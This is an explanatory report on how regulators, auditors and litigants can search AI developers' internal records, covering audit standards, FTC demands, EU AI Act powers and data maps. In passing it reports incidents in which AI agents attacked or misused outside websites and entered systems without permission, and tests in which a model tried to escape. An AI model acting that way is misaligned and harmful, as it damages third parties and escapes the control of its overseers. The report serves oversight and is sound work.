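# How completely regulators and auditors can search AI developers' internal records

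## What a complete search of a developer's records means

AI developers' internal records include logs of computing jobs, lists of training data, safety test results, and staff messages about all of these. Regulators, auditors, parties to lawsuits and the developers themselves search these records, usually to establish how much computing power went into a model, what data it was trained on, or what the developer knew about its dangers.

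Many such searches end with a statement that the investigator found nothing more. That statement alone shows very little, because nothing more may exist, or the investigator may have read the files of only two teams out of six or searched for a phrase the engineers never used. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know where the investigator looked, how well the method recognised relevant material, and whether anyone compared the result with evidence from outside the company's own files.

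### Completeness, accuracy and access

Completeness is the degree to which a search found, or a declaration included, everything it should have. Accuracy is whether what the company declared is true. Suppose a developer carried out ten training runs in a year, each of which fitted a model to data on a large number of chips. If it declares only nine, with correct figures, its declaration is accurate but incomplete, and an investigator who checks only the figures will miss the omission. If it declares all ten but halves one of the figures, its declaration is complete but inaccurate, and the same check will catch the error.

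An auditor with authority to open any file can still miss records, because the auditor first has to learn that they exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of leading AI companies. At the second level, which takes months, auditors receive samples of training and testing logs, see records of how the company allocated its computing power, and interview staff in several departments. The paper lists undisclosed training runs among the things such an audit cannot detect, because the auditors assume that the areas they sampled resemble the rest and that the company is not deceiving them. At the third level, which the paper treats as not yet feasible, auditors may examine any system, process or decision. Even then, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect major undisclosed runs only if there is adequate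 compute accounting, meaning a systematic tally of where the computing power went.

Access is often much narrower than a complete search would require. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says the review relied mainly on responses to detailed assumptions and much less on direct inspection of the underlying sensitive evidence.

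### The records and where they lie

Records of computing power are the most regular of the three main kinds. A job scheduler is software that divides a cluster's chips among users, and its log typically shows who submitted each job, how many chips it used, and when it started and ended. The infrastructure team usually runs the scheduler, and a large developer may have a separate one for each cluster. Cloud bills show chip-hours and charges but seldom the purpose of the work, and both the finance department and the cloud provider have copies. Chip inventories list the processors that the company owns or rents at each site, which puts an upper limit on how much computation those sites could have done in a given period.

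Research teams keep lists of training datasets, often in spreadsheets or in the configuration files of individual runs. Ingestion logs record what the company's automated pipelines copied, from where and when. The legal or partnerships team keeps the licences, and another team maintains the storage that holds the data. These sources can conflict without anyone having lied. A team may download a collection and never train on it, or train on a filtered copy under a new name, so a list of what is in storage does not establish what a model was trained on.

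Safety records are the most scattered. They include test transcripts, each of which records an AI system's inputs, reasoning text, actions and outputs during one run. The team that ran the test or an outside testing firm may hold them, and there can be so many that a search misses relevant ones, as happened when Anthropic searched its own transcripts in 2026. Incident tickets are in engineering or security trackers, chats in messaging systems, memos in shared drives and personal folders, and board papers with whoever supports the board.

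Gomez and colleagues sort the same material into four layers: structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, designs of controls), operational (staff interviews, incident records, test outputs) and technical (logs, codebases, monitoring systems). This helps because a search limited to the structural layer mostly shows how the company meant to work. They give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting firm breached in 2017. It had documented risk registers and incident procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An investigator could have collected all those governance documents and missed the problem.

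Much of the scattering of records has innocent causes. Teams buy or build the tools that suit them. A developer may restrict knowledge of an unreleased model to the people working on it, so a manager elsewhere may truthfully deny knowing about a run. Export controls, privacy law and trade-secret protection can each limit who may see a file. A subsidiary or other affiliate may own the data centre or employ the contractors, and a request to the parent company may not reach it. Growth makes this worse. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic's doubling of its workforce to 1,300 by 2025 as the sort of change that creates new departments and reporting lines between audits.

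Some records are held outside the company. Cloud providers keep billing and machine logs, and outside testers keep transcripts. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer usually has several models to examine, including intermediate versions, internal research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and sometimes custom models transferred to a data centre that a customer controls. They use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the most visible or best-behaved system and treats it as representative of the rest. Auditors can easily make the same mistake with records, because the flagship product normally has the best-organised files.

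### The two directions of testing

Financial auditors have long had to check for missing items, and their solution carries over well to developers' records. Accounts contain several kinds of claims, which auditors call assertions. *AS 1105*, the audit-evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), distinguishes existence or occurrence (the recorded assets exist and the recorded transactions happened), completeness (the accounts include every transaction and account that they should), and valuation (the amounts are right). Accuracy, as used above, covers both existence and valuation.

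A test of one assertion may reveal nothing about another, and the auditor's starting point determines which assertion is tested. The international counterpart, ISA 500, illustrates this with unpaid bills. In the Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), an auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can check the recorded debts. If the auditor suspects understatement, checking the recorded debts "would not be relevant", since the missing debt is not among them. The auditor should instead look at payments made after the period closed, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements, and notes of goods received that match no invoice. SAICA (2017), the South African accountancy institute, gives the general rule in guidance last updated in 2022. It says the auditor should work out what ought to be in the accounts, select items from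 that, and check whether they are there.

Suppose a developer has declared 12 large training runs to a regulator. An auditor starts from the declaration and looks for each run in the scheduler log. The auditor finds all 12, but one lasted 40 days and the developer had declared 20. This test of accuracy has revealed an error. However carefully the auditor repeats it, though, the auditor will not find a run that the developer left out, because the test covers only declared runs.

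To check whether a developer has declared all its large training runs, the auditor starts with the cloud provider's bills and picks out every block of more than 1,000 chips that ran for over a week. Suppose there are 16. Twelve match declared runs, two are continuations of declared runs after hardware failures, one was serving customers, and one trained a model that the developer never declared. The declaration therefore covered 12 of at least 13 runs. There could be more, because an undeclared run on a partner's cluster would not appear in the bills this developer received.

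The second test is therefore only as reliable as the records it starts from. Under both standards, auditors who rely on information produced by the company must obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete or, in the PCAOB's wording, test the controls over its accuracy and completeness. That rule covers a scheduler log that the developer exports for the audit. SAICA notes that the check is harder where systems are complex, where source documents aren't numbered in sequence, or where there are no paper documents. Job numbers often run in sequence, so an investigator can spot a missing job much more easily than a missing chat message or memo.

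Evidence is generally more reliable when its source is independent and knowledgeable. A cloud provider knows how many chips it rented out but may not know what ran on them. A bill written by an outsider is not necessarily independent evidence, because the company could alter it before giving it to the auditor. When a company passes on electronic information that it received from elsewhere, PCAOB requires the auditor either to test whether the company modified it or to test the controls over its handling. The way the auditor selects items also limits the conclusion. If the auditor had examined only the three most suspicious blocks on the bill, PCAOB's rules would not allow the auditor to project the results to the other 13.

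Asking people is the weakest way to show that nothing is missing. Under the auditing standard ISA 500, inquiry may well reveal a misstatement, but inquiry alone is ordinarily not sufficient evidence that there is none.

These rules cover audits of financial statements and do not by themselves bind anyone examining a register of training runs. They are also under revision. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes ISA 500, released a new draft for consultation in August 2026 (IAASB, 2026). The main change, according to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by the Australian standards board, is that auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of all information they use as evidence, whereas today they need only consider them. Completeness would remain one of the attributes that make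 information reliable, along with accuracy, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The final standard is due in the last quarter of 2027, according to IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), and the draft allows about 18 months more before it applies, so the existing text should govern audits until about 2029.

An auditor can look for unrecorded debts through creditors, who keep their own records and want to be paid. Computing power leaves comparable traces in bills and chip inventories, and licensed data leave some in contracts and payments. But a worried message from one engineer to another may not be recorded anywhere else. Completeness testing therefore works best for compute and worst for what the company knew about safety. To establish what it knew, investigators depend far more on searching the documents themselves.

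### What a search can miss

Suppose that 100 records bear on a known defect in a model. The investigator collects files from the research and safety teams. These files are the search population, the full set of records to be searched, and they include 70 of the 100. The other 30 are in an outside tester's files and in a product group's chat channel that nobody mentioned. Missing them is a coverage failure, and better search terms cannot find them because they were never in the search population.

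The search then returns 80 records, of which 56 are relevant and 24 are not. Missing the other 14 relevant records in the collection is a detection failure, which may have happened because the engineers referred to the defect by a nickname.

Recall is the share of relevant records in the search population that the search found, here 56 out of 70, or 80%. Precision is the share of returned records that are relevant, here 56 out of 80, or 70%. Low precision means the investigator spends time reading irrelevant records. If recall is low, the investigator misses evidence without noticing, because nobody reads the records that the search set aside unless someone decides to sample them.

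Recall doesn't count the 30 relevant records outside the collection, so the investigator in this example can truthfully report recall of 80% after finding only 56 of the 100 that exist. A perfect search of the same files would raise the total from 56 to 70. Adding the tester's files and the chat channel, and searching everything with the same 80% recall, would raise it to 80. Real investigators don't know how many relevant records are in the collection or how many exist overall. They can estimate the first number by sampling, but for the second they need some trace from outside the collection, as the auditor of the training runs did.

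### Who searches, and for what

How complete a search must be depends on the question. Regulators generally want to know whether a company met a duty, such as declaring every model above a threshold of computing power. Under that duty, omitting a model is as serious as reporting a false figure. Regulators may also be able to compel answers, though their powers vary from law to law.

A litigant can often manage with a much less complete search. One memo showing that an executive knew of a defect before release may decide a case, even if the search misses most of the other relevant records. But the opposing company usually runs the search, so if no memo turns up, the litigant has to judge without access to the records whether it does not exist or the search missed it.

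Contracted auditors want enough evidence to support an opinion within the contract's time and budget. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the second level $1 million or more. An audit that could detect major hidden training runs would cost several million dollars a year.

Developers also search their own records, and are the best placed to do so, both to answer the other three truthfully and to learn of problems before anyone else does. An internal audit team reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a company could restrict its most sensitive material to that team, or even to the team's head. They concede that outsiders may see an internal audit as lacking independence, and that auditors who come from the technical or safety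 teams may end up reviewing controls they recently helped to design.

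## Establishing what an investigator may demand

Outsiders need a legal right or an invitation to see a developer's records, and the terms of that access largely determine which records they can search. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, uses civil investigative demands to compel documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit. In the European Union, the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission separate powers to request information, evaluate a model and, for some products, inspect offices.

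| | FTC civil investigative demand | EU request for information (Article 91) | EU model evaluation (Article 92) | EU inspection (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any person or organisation that may hold relevant material | The provider of a general-purpose AI model | The provider of the model | Mainly a provider whose AI system runs on its own or its group's model |
| What it covers | Documents, objects and answers that the demand describes | Documentation the Act requires, plus anything needed to assess compliance | The model, possibly with weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Books, data and other material on any medium |
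| Affiliates and partners | Only material the recipient controls, but the FTC can serve others separately | No separate power over partners | No separate power over partners | Providers in the same group, at premises in the EU |
| Questions to staff | Yes, under oath | No power to compel interviews | No power to compel interviews | Yes, during the inspection |
| Who searches | The recipient | The provider | Officials or their experts test the model | Officials |
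| Penalty for an incomplete answer | A court order, then contempt for disobeying it | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same maximum fine for withholding access | Fines, and daily payments until the company complies |

### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating the AI industry. Capelouto and Gold reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) that the investigation had begun earlier in the year. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as first reported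 by Curi in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). An FTC spokesman said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them.

The FTC's interest in marketing follows from its legal remit. The governing statute, U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–1*, lets the agency demand material relevant to unfair or deceptive practices or to antitrust violations, but gives it no general authority over AI safety. A memo about a model's defect is plainly relevant if the company was telling customers that the model was safe. The FTC would find it harder to justify demanding a memo about a research model that no customer had used or heard of, although an attack by such a model on somebody else's website might count as an unfair practice.

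A commissioner must sign each FTC demand, under a resolution of the whole Commission. The demand must state the suspected conduct and describe each class of documents precisely enough for the recipient to identify them. The recipient then searches its own records and assembles the material. It must let an FTC official inspect and copy that material at its main place of business or, by agreement, send copies. The section does not let the FTC search the company's records itself.

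When the FTC demands documents, the statute requires a certificate of complete production, in which somebody with knowledge of the production swears that the company has handed over all the demanded material in its "possession, custody, or control". A person responsible for the company's written answers must give a similar certificate, which also covers information within the company's knowledge. That makes written questions useful at the start of an investigation. A company may have no document that lists every system in which it stores test transcripts, but if the FTC asks for such a list, the company has to answer from what its people know.

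A certificate can be true and still leave out much of what matters. Suppose that the FTC asks for all reports of incidents in which a model entered an outside system without permission, and that 60 records might qualify:

- The developer's own tracker holds 30 clear reports.
- An outside tester holds 10 more, and its contract entitles the developer to copies. US courts generally treat a legal right to obtain a document as control, so the certificate should cover these.
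- Another tester holds 5, under a contract that gives the developer no such right. The certificate need not cover them.
- The remaining 15 are tickets that engineers labelled "unexpected browsing", and nobody has established whether the model got in.

If the developer reads the demand as excluding the 15 unclear tickets, it can hand over 40 records and truthfully swear that it has produced everything. A careful FTC lawyer would also have asked for suspected incidents and served a separate demand on the second tester.

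The signatory may also be honestly wrong. The statute does not require the signatory to run the search or know every record system, and in practice a lawyer may rely on what each team reported. If a team forgot something, the lawyer will swear to a production that omits it. The oath gives the company a strong reason to search carefully and identifies someone the FTC can question later, but it cannot fix an omission the signatory doesn't know about.

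The section sets no fine for an incomplete production. The FTC must petition a federal district court to enforce the demand, and only someone who disobeys the court's final order can be punished for contempt. Anyone who knowingly swears to a false certificate risks prosecution under general perjury and false-statement laws. A company that honestly but carelessly omits records will usually face little more than a second round of production, and only if the FTC discovers the omission.

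Testimony is one way to discover it. An FTC investigator questions the witness under oath and in private, with the witness's lawyer present. The statute provides only for testimony to the FTC itself, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency could make the companies testify before Congress. The witness may refuse to answer on grounds of privilege, including the privilege against self-incrimination, and the FTC may ask a court to compel an answer. The investigator can test the certificate by asking who searched which systems, what terms they used and whom they never asked. The engineer who maintains the transcript store may be a better witness for this than an executive, because the engineer probably knows more about what is in it. The FTC can demand testimony from anyone who may have relevant information.

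The same breadth lets the FTC demand information from outside partners. The official who confirmed the investigation named METR, which had analysed incidents for both companies under access agreements, and CBS News reported that demands to third parties would follow. The FTC has also demanded information from cloud providers before. O'Brien (2024), in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*, reported compulsory orders to Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as to Anthropic and OpenAI, although those orders concerned investments and partnerships. The FTC can also serve demands on companies abroad where US courts have jurisdiction over them.

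An inquiry can fail, whatever its legal powers, if it sends its demands to the wrong recipients. The FTC said this had happened to its 2024 study when it ordered nine companies in October 2026 to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, the agency said that the earlier study had examined only consultancies acting as middlemen, and that it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" as a result.

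### The European Commission's requests

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on developers to offer it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model in the spring, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a similar offer. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, took effect on 2 August. At about the same time, Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that both companies had told the Commission about their hacking incidents before making them public.

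The European Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, on Mondaq, describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said the replies were about safety and security. The Mondaq account is probably the better guide to who received which request, because it distinguishes the two groups in more detail. The Commission has not named the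 companies.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about incidents involving their AI agents, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported. The requests have already led to a dispute over which models the Act covers. Some legal experts argue that it covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules would not be applied during testing, but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. If the experts are right, a developer could refuse to hand over transcripts of a test that went wrong in this way, provided the model was unreleased. The Commission's reading would require the developer to hand them over, but perhaps not the transcripts of earlier tests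 in which the same model tried to get out and failed. An investigator would also need those to find out whether the company had had any warning.

*Article 91* in the European Commission's edition of the Act lets the Commission ask for the documentation the Act already requires providers to write, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete. The article doesn't require a sworn certificate.

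The penalty is more direct than in the United States. *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition allows a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million and one with €100 million up to €15 million. The Commission does not need a court order, although the company can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice. Including negligence matters because many incomplete answers come from poor searching rather than concealment. A developer that never asked its partnerships team about licensed datasets could be fined even if nobody lied.

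An incomplete answer also carries risk for years afterwards. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow it to reopen a closed case if it had relied on incomplete information. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, excluding any time a court spends reviewing the Commission's decision.

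#### Evaluating a model

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate large-scale risks from the most advanced models, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* in the European Commission's edition mentions access through programming interfaces and source code. The implementing regulation goes further and lets the Commission request the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to stop logging the evaluators' activity, which prevents the developer from learning what they are testing for.

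Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats information requests as the foundation and evaluation as the next step when they fall short. But evaluation is a poor substitute for information requests if the aim is a complete search of a developer's records. An evaluator with a model's weights can find out that it readily helps to break into websites, but not whether the developer's safety team found the same thing in March or who received its report. The evaluator also examines only the model named in the Commission's decision, and so would miss an undisclosed sister model.

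#### Inspecting offices

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives officials a right to enter premises. The EU added that right for AI systems in July 2026, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). An AI system here means the product people use, such as a chatbot, rather than the model underneath. According to *Article 75* in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, appears to fit that description. The AI Office also supervises AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

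For these systems, *Article 75a*, as the Future of Life Institute publishes it, comes closest to giving officials a real power of search. They may enter business premises in the Union, examine books and data on any medium, take copies, ask staff to explain documents, and seal rooms and records during the inspection. If the company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them, using the police if necessary. The AI Office must get a judge's permission where national law requires it. It may also order a company to retain data and documents. A company that refuses an inspection, or gives incomplete answers during one, can face daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

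The AI Office can also ask for information about these systems, either by simple request or by formal decision. A company need not answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. In a formal decision, the AI Office must warn of fines for incomplete answers as well as incorrect or misleading ones. Article 75c, which sets the fines, does not repeat this distinction. It penalises incomplete information in reply to "a request", so a company that answers a simple request truthfully but only in part cannot be sure it will avoid a fine.

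The inspection power has two gaps for anyone investigating a frontier developer. First, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the United States, so the power doesn't reach their main research offices. Second, the power is for supervising AI systems, whereas the duties to document training data and assess the largest risks apply to models. An official who found a memo about a model while inspecting a chatbot could probably use it, because the article allows such information to be used for any purpose of the AI Act. It is less clear whether the AI Office could inspect a chatbot mainly to look for records about the model, and a developer would have good reason to challenge this in court.

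### State laws and the White House measures

State laws in the United States rely mostly on reports from the developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted text for five years, which preserves it in case it is demanded later. New York's RAISE Act also requires reports of safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developers registering from November 2026, according to WXXI News (October 2026), in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*. Registration lets the state know which developers to ask for information, but developers can report only the incidents they have found and recognised,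 so the completeness of the reports depends on the developers' own searches.

States can also sue. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A lawsuit gives the plaintiffs a right to relevant documents and sworn testimony under a judge's supervision. Litigants elsewhere have used this process to obtain court orders on training data.

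The federal government has meanwhile added two measures with much weaker backing. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that showed its auditor only half of the relevant records would break no law by that alone, although the FTC might consider this deceptive if the company had told the public that the audit was complete. The accord did not delay the FTC's own investigation, which became news a day later, according to Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*.

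In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal unit for AI, issued a notice after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government and other websites. NDTV Profit reported that officials were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with incidents. Infobae described an order to report safety incidents immediately, and added that Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed some earlier notices. Neither account mentions a statute behind the requirement or a penalty for ignoring it. Companies still have practical reasons to comply, because FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the group and the FTC has compulsory powers. But the notice covers incidents a company already knows about, and gives nobody a right to look for others.

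### What a developer can keep back

All of these powers have limits, and developers have reasonable arguments for most of them.

#### Legal privilege

Privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A company can cite it to ask the FTC to modify or set aside a demand, and a witness can cite it to refuse to answer a question. Developers argue that engineers will not speak frankly to the company's lawyers about a dangerous defect if a regulator can read the notes, and that the company would then learn less about its own models. The usual reply is that privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts. Copying a lawyer into an email, for example, does not make the attached test results privileged.

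Legal privilege can keep the most useful documents from an investigator. If lawyers direct a company's investigation of an incident, their report may be the only document that puts the events in order. The investigator then receives 40,000 pages of raw logs without the ten-page report that explains them. A list of withheld documents, with dates, authors and general subjects, at least shows that such a report exists. Privilege may be narrower in Europe. The Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that, in Commission competition investigations, privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. The EU AI Act's articles on information requests and evaluations do not mention privilege, so it is unclear whether the same rule applies to them.

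#### Trade secrets and security

Developers have a strong case for caution about model weights and training methods, since a thief could use a stolen copy immediately. In the spring, journalists asked the Commission whether giving officials access would itself create a security risk. The Decoder reported that a Commission spokesman promised precautions but gave no specifics. The July regulation now requires outside experts to maintain security protocols and declare their interests. It also requires the Commission to protect business secrets in its files, and lets it limit access to the full documents to named outside lawyers and technical experts. These rules restrict whom the Commission may show a document to, but they don't entitle the developer to withhold it from the Commission.

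That seems a reasonable division for documents, which officials can hold securely. It works less well for weights, where it is probably safest for evaluators to work on the developer's own machines, because they then depend on the developer to show them the right ones.

#### Records abroad

The FTC's certificate covers everything within the recipient's control and makes no exception for files on foreign servers. A developer may object, sometimes correctly, that another country's privacy or secrecy law forbids the transfer. EU officials can enter only premises in the Union, while much of the material is in the United States. Article 75a allows remote inspections and covers data in any medium, but it does not specify whether officials in a Dublin office could require staff there to open a folder on a server in California. The Commission's firmer option for such files is a request under Article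 91, with a possible fine based on worldwide turnover, but the developer then does the searching.

#### Definitions and negotiated production

A demand covers only what its definitions include. Companies can fairly complain that nobody can comply with a vague demand or honestly swear that they have, and the US statute requires definite descriptions of the material demanded. Agencies have responded by writing very broad definitions. National Law Review reported that the FTC's October orders on pricing define "document" to include chats, texts, files on employees' own devices, and content in AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. An AI developer's staff probably do much of their work in such tools, so a demand that left them out could miss most of an engineer's notes.

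Broad definitions lead companies to negotiate the scope of a demand. The pricing orders require the companies to confer with FTC staff within 14 days and to answer within 45. National Law Review advises recipients to begin discussing the scope early and to consider petitioning to narrow it. Under the statute on civil investigative demands, a recipient usually has at most 20 days to file such a petition. Filing pauses the deadline for the disputed parts of the demand, but the company must still comply with the rest. In Europe, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before sending a request.

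Suppose that 120 employees dealt with a model's safety, and the company and the agency agree to search the files of 25. If those 25 hold 900 of the 1,000 relevant records, the company avoids nearly four-fifths of the collection work and the agency loses a tenth of the evidence. But the missing 100 records are unlikely to be a random sample. They may all come from one small team that ran the model on a partner's cluster, in which case the agency loses all the evidence about one incident. The company can still certify that it has produced everything the narrowed demand required.

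Cost is the developers' best argument for bargaining. Anthropic warned in its October filing for a stock-market listing that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Infobae. An agency also benefits from receiving fewer irrelevant files. It can reasonably insist on a written list of the people, systems and dates that the two sides agreed to leave out, and on the right to return to them.

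### The position in December 2026

No regulator had fully tested these powers by December. Infobae reported that, as of 4 November, the FTC had announced no action against Anthropic or OpenAI and no dates for testimony. Ferguson had told Reuters in September that reviews of logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. The FTC had not yet sent its first demands, so he was presumably relying on reviews by the companies or their chosen evaluators. The October demands give the FTC its first chance to obtain those logs under oath. The European Commission's requests are not findings that anyone broke the law, and it had named no company in connection with a fine when Arab48 described the Commission's review of the replies.

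Congress is likely to become another route to developers' records in the new year. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Committees can demand documents and testimony to help them write laws, so unlike the FTC, they need not suspect a deceptive practice. It is still unsettled who would lead an inquiry into AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a single select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. If they succeed, a developer could face overlapping demands from committees that define an incident differently, and each committee would receive a different part of the same records.

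## Listing the units and systems that hold records, and preserving them

Investigators usually start with a data map, which lists an organisation's record systems, who runs each one, what it holds and how long it keeps records. They use the map to learn which teams and systems to ask about. They need it early because many systems delete records automatically, and people can only stop the deletion in systems they know about.

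### Making a data map

The company normally makes the first version of the list, since only its staff can describe most of the systems. They begin with the legal entities: the parent, its subsidiaries, joint ventures, and any affiliate that owns a data centre or employs contractors. They then list each entity's teams and the dates each team began and ended. Old organisation charts are as useful as the current one for this, because a team that closed may have passed its files to two successors or to none.

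The next items to list are projects and their code names. An engineer writing about a model six months before its launch will probably use its code name, so a search for the public name would miss the message. Chat-channel names, software repositories and requests for computing power often contain code names that nobody mentioned in an interview.

The mapmakers then list the record systems that each team and project uses. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to include prompts, outputs, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text), telemetry (automatic measurements of how software runs) and the retention settings of each. An entry for a store of test transcripts might give the store's location in a cloud account, the period it covers, and a rule that deletes each transcript after 90 days unless someone flags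 it. The entry should also name both the team leader who decides what goes into the store and the engineer who administers it, because the leader may not know whether the deletion rule works and the engineer may not know what the transcripts are about.

One product can have several retention periods, so a map of records with a single line for "user logs" can be wrong about most of them. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said it permanently removes a consumer's deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. It also removes inputs and outputs from the logs of its API, the interface through which other software uses its models, after 30 days. Administrators at ChatGPT Enterprise customers choose how long to keep their own conversations. Some API customers have agreements under which OpenAI never logs their inputs and outputs.

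Finally, the map should include the outside organizations that hold records: cloud providers, data suppliers, contractors who rate a model's answers, and testing firms, such as the evaluation partner involved in Anthropic's 2026 incidents. Each organization's contract should show whether the developer can demand copies and when the organization may delete its own.

Data maps go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues note that professional standards require internal auditors to reassess a company's risks at least once a year, and that the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. They also cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. A company that updates its data map annually could fall three releases behind, so quarterly updates seem a better minimum.

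### Testing the map against other records

People forget systems they rarely use, and some have reasons to leave some out. An investigator can check the map for missing systems the way an auditor looks for undeclared training runs, by starting from records that other departments keep for their own purposes.

| Source | Usual keeper | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Human resources | A team, or people who have left | Contractors and an affiliate's employees |
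| Identity and access system, which controls logins | IT or security | An application or restricted group that nobody listed | Shared accounts and tools with separate logins |
| Vendor payments | Finance | An outside tester or data supplier | Unpaid partners and subcontractors |
| Storage bills | Finance and the cloud provider | A large store that nobody listed | What is in the store, and very small stores |
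| Network inventory | IT or security | Servers and other devices on the company's network | Outside services and personal phones |

Suppose a developer's data map lists three firms that tested its models during the year. The investigator obtains the finance department's list of payments and identifies the 60 vendors to which the research, safety and security departments paid more than $10,000. After reading the contracts, the investigator rules out 48, mostly recruiters, equipment suppliers and travel agents. The other 12 might hold records about models. The map lists 11 of them: three cloud providers, five data suppliers and the three testing firms. It omits the twelfth, which received $180,000 for "professional services".

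The contract shows that the firm spent six weeks trying to make an unreleased model break into computers. The firm kept the transcripts in its own cloud account and promised to delete them 90 days after the developer paid the final invoice. The developer paid on 10 March. The investigator reads the contract on 2 May, 53 days later, and has 37 days left to stop the deletion.

The map listed 11 of the 12 vendors, but the missing firm may hold the only transcripts that matter, so the map can't be called 92% complete. The payments also won't reveal a tester that worked in exchange for free access to the model, or one that an affiliate paid. Because the company supplied the list of payments, the investigator should check the total against the audited accounts, in case someone removed a vendor before handing it over.

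### Components that someone else examines

Financial auditors have a similar difficulty when a company has subsidiaries in many countries and other firms audit some of them. Under the international standard on group audits, ISA 600 (Revised), the lead auditor divides the group into components, which may be subsidiaries, business units or activities, and decides what work each one needs. The lead auditor may ask a local auditor to do this work, but must consider the local auditor's competence and independence, direct and review the work, and judge whether the evidence is sufficient. The lead auditor remains responsible for the opinion on the whole group. American rules also let the lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm if the audit report discloses it.

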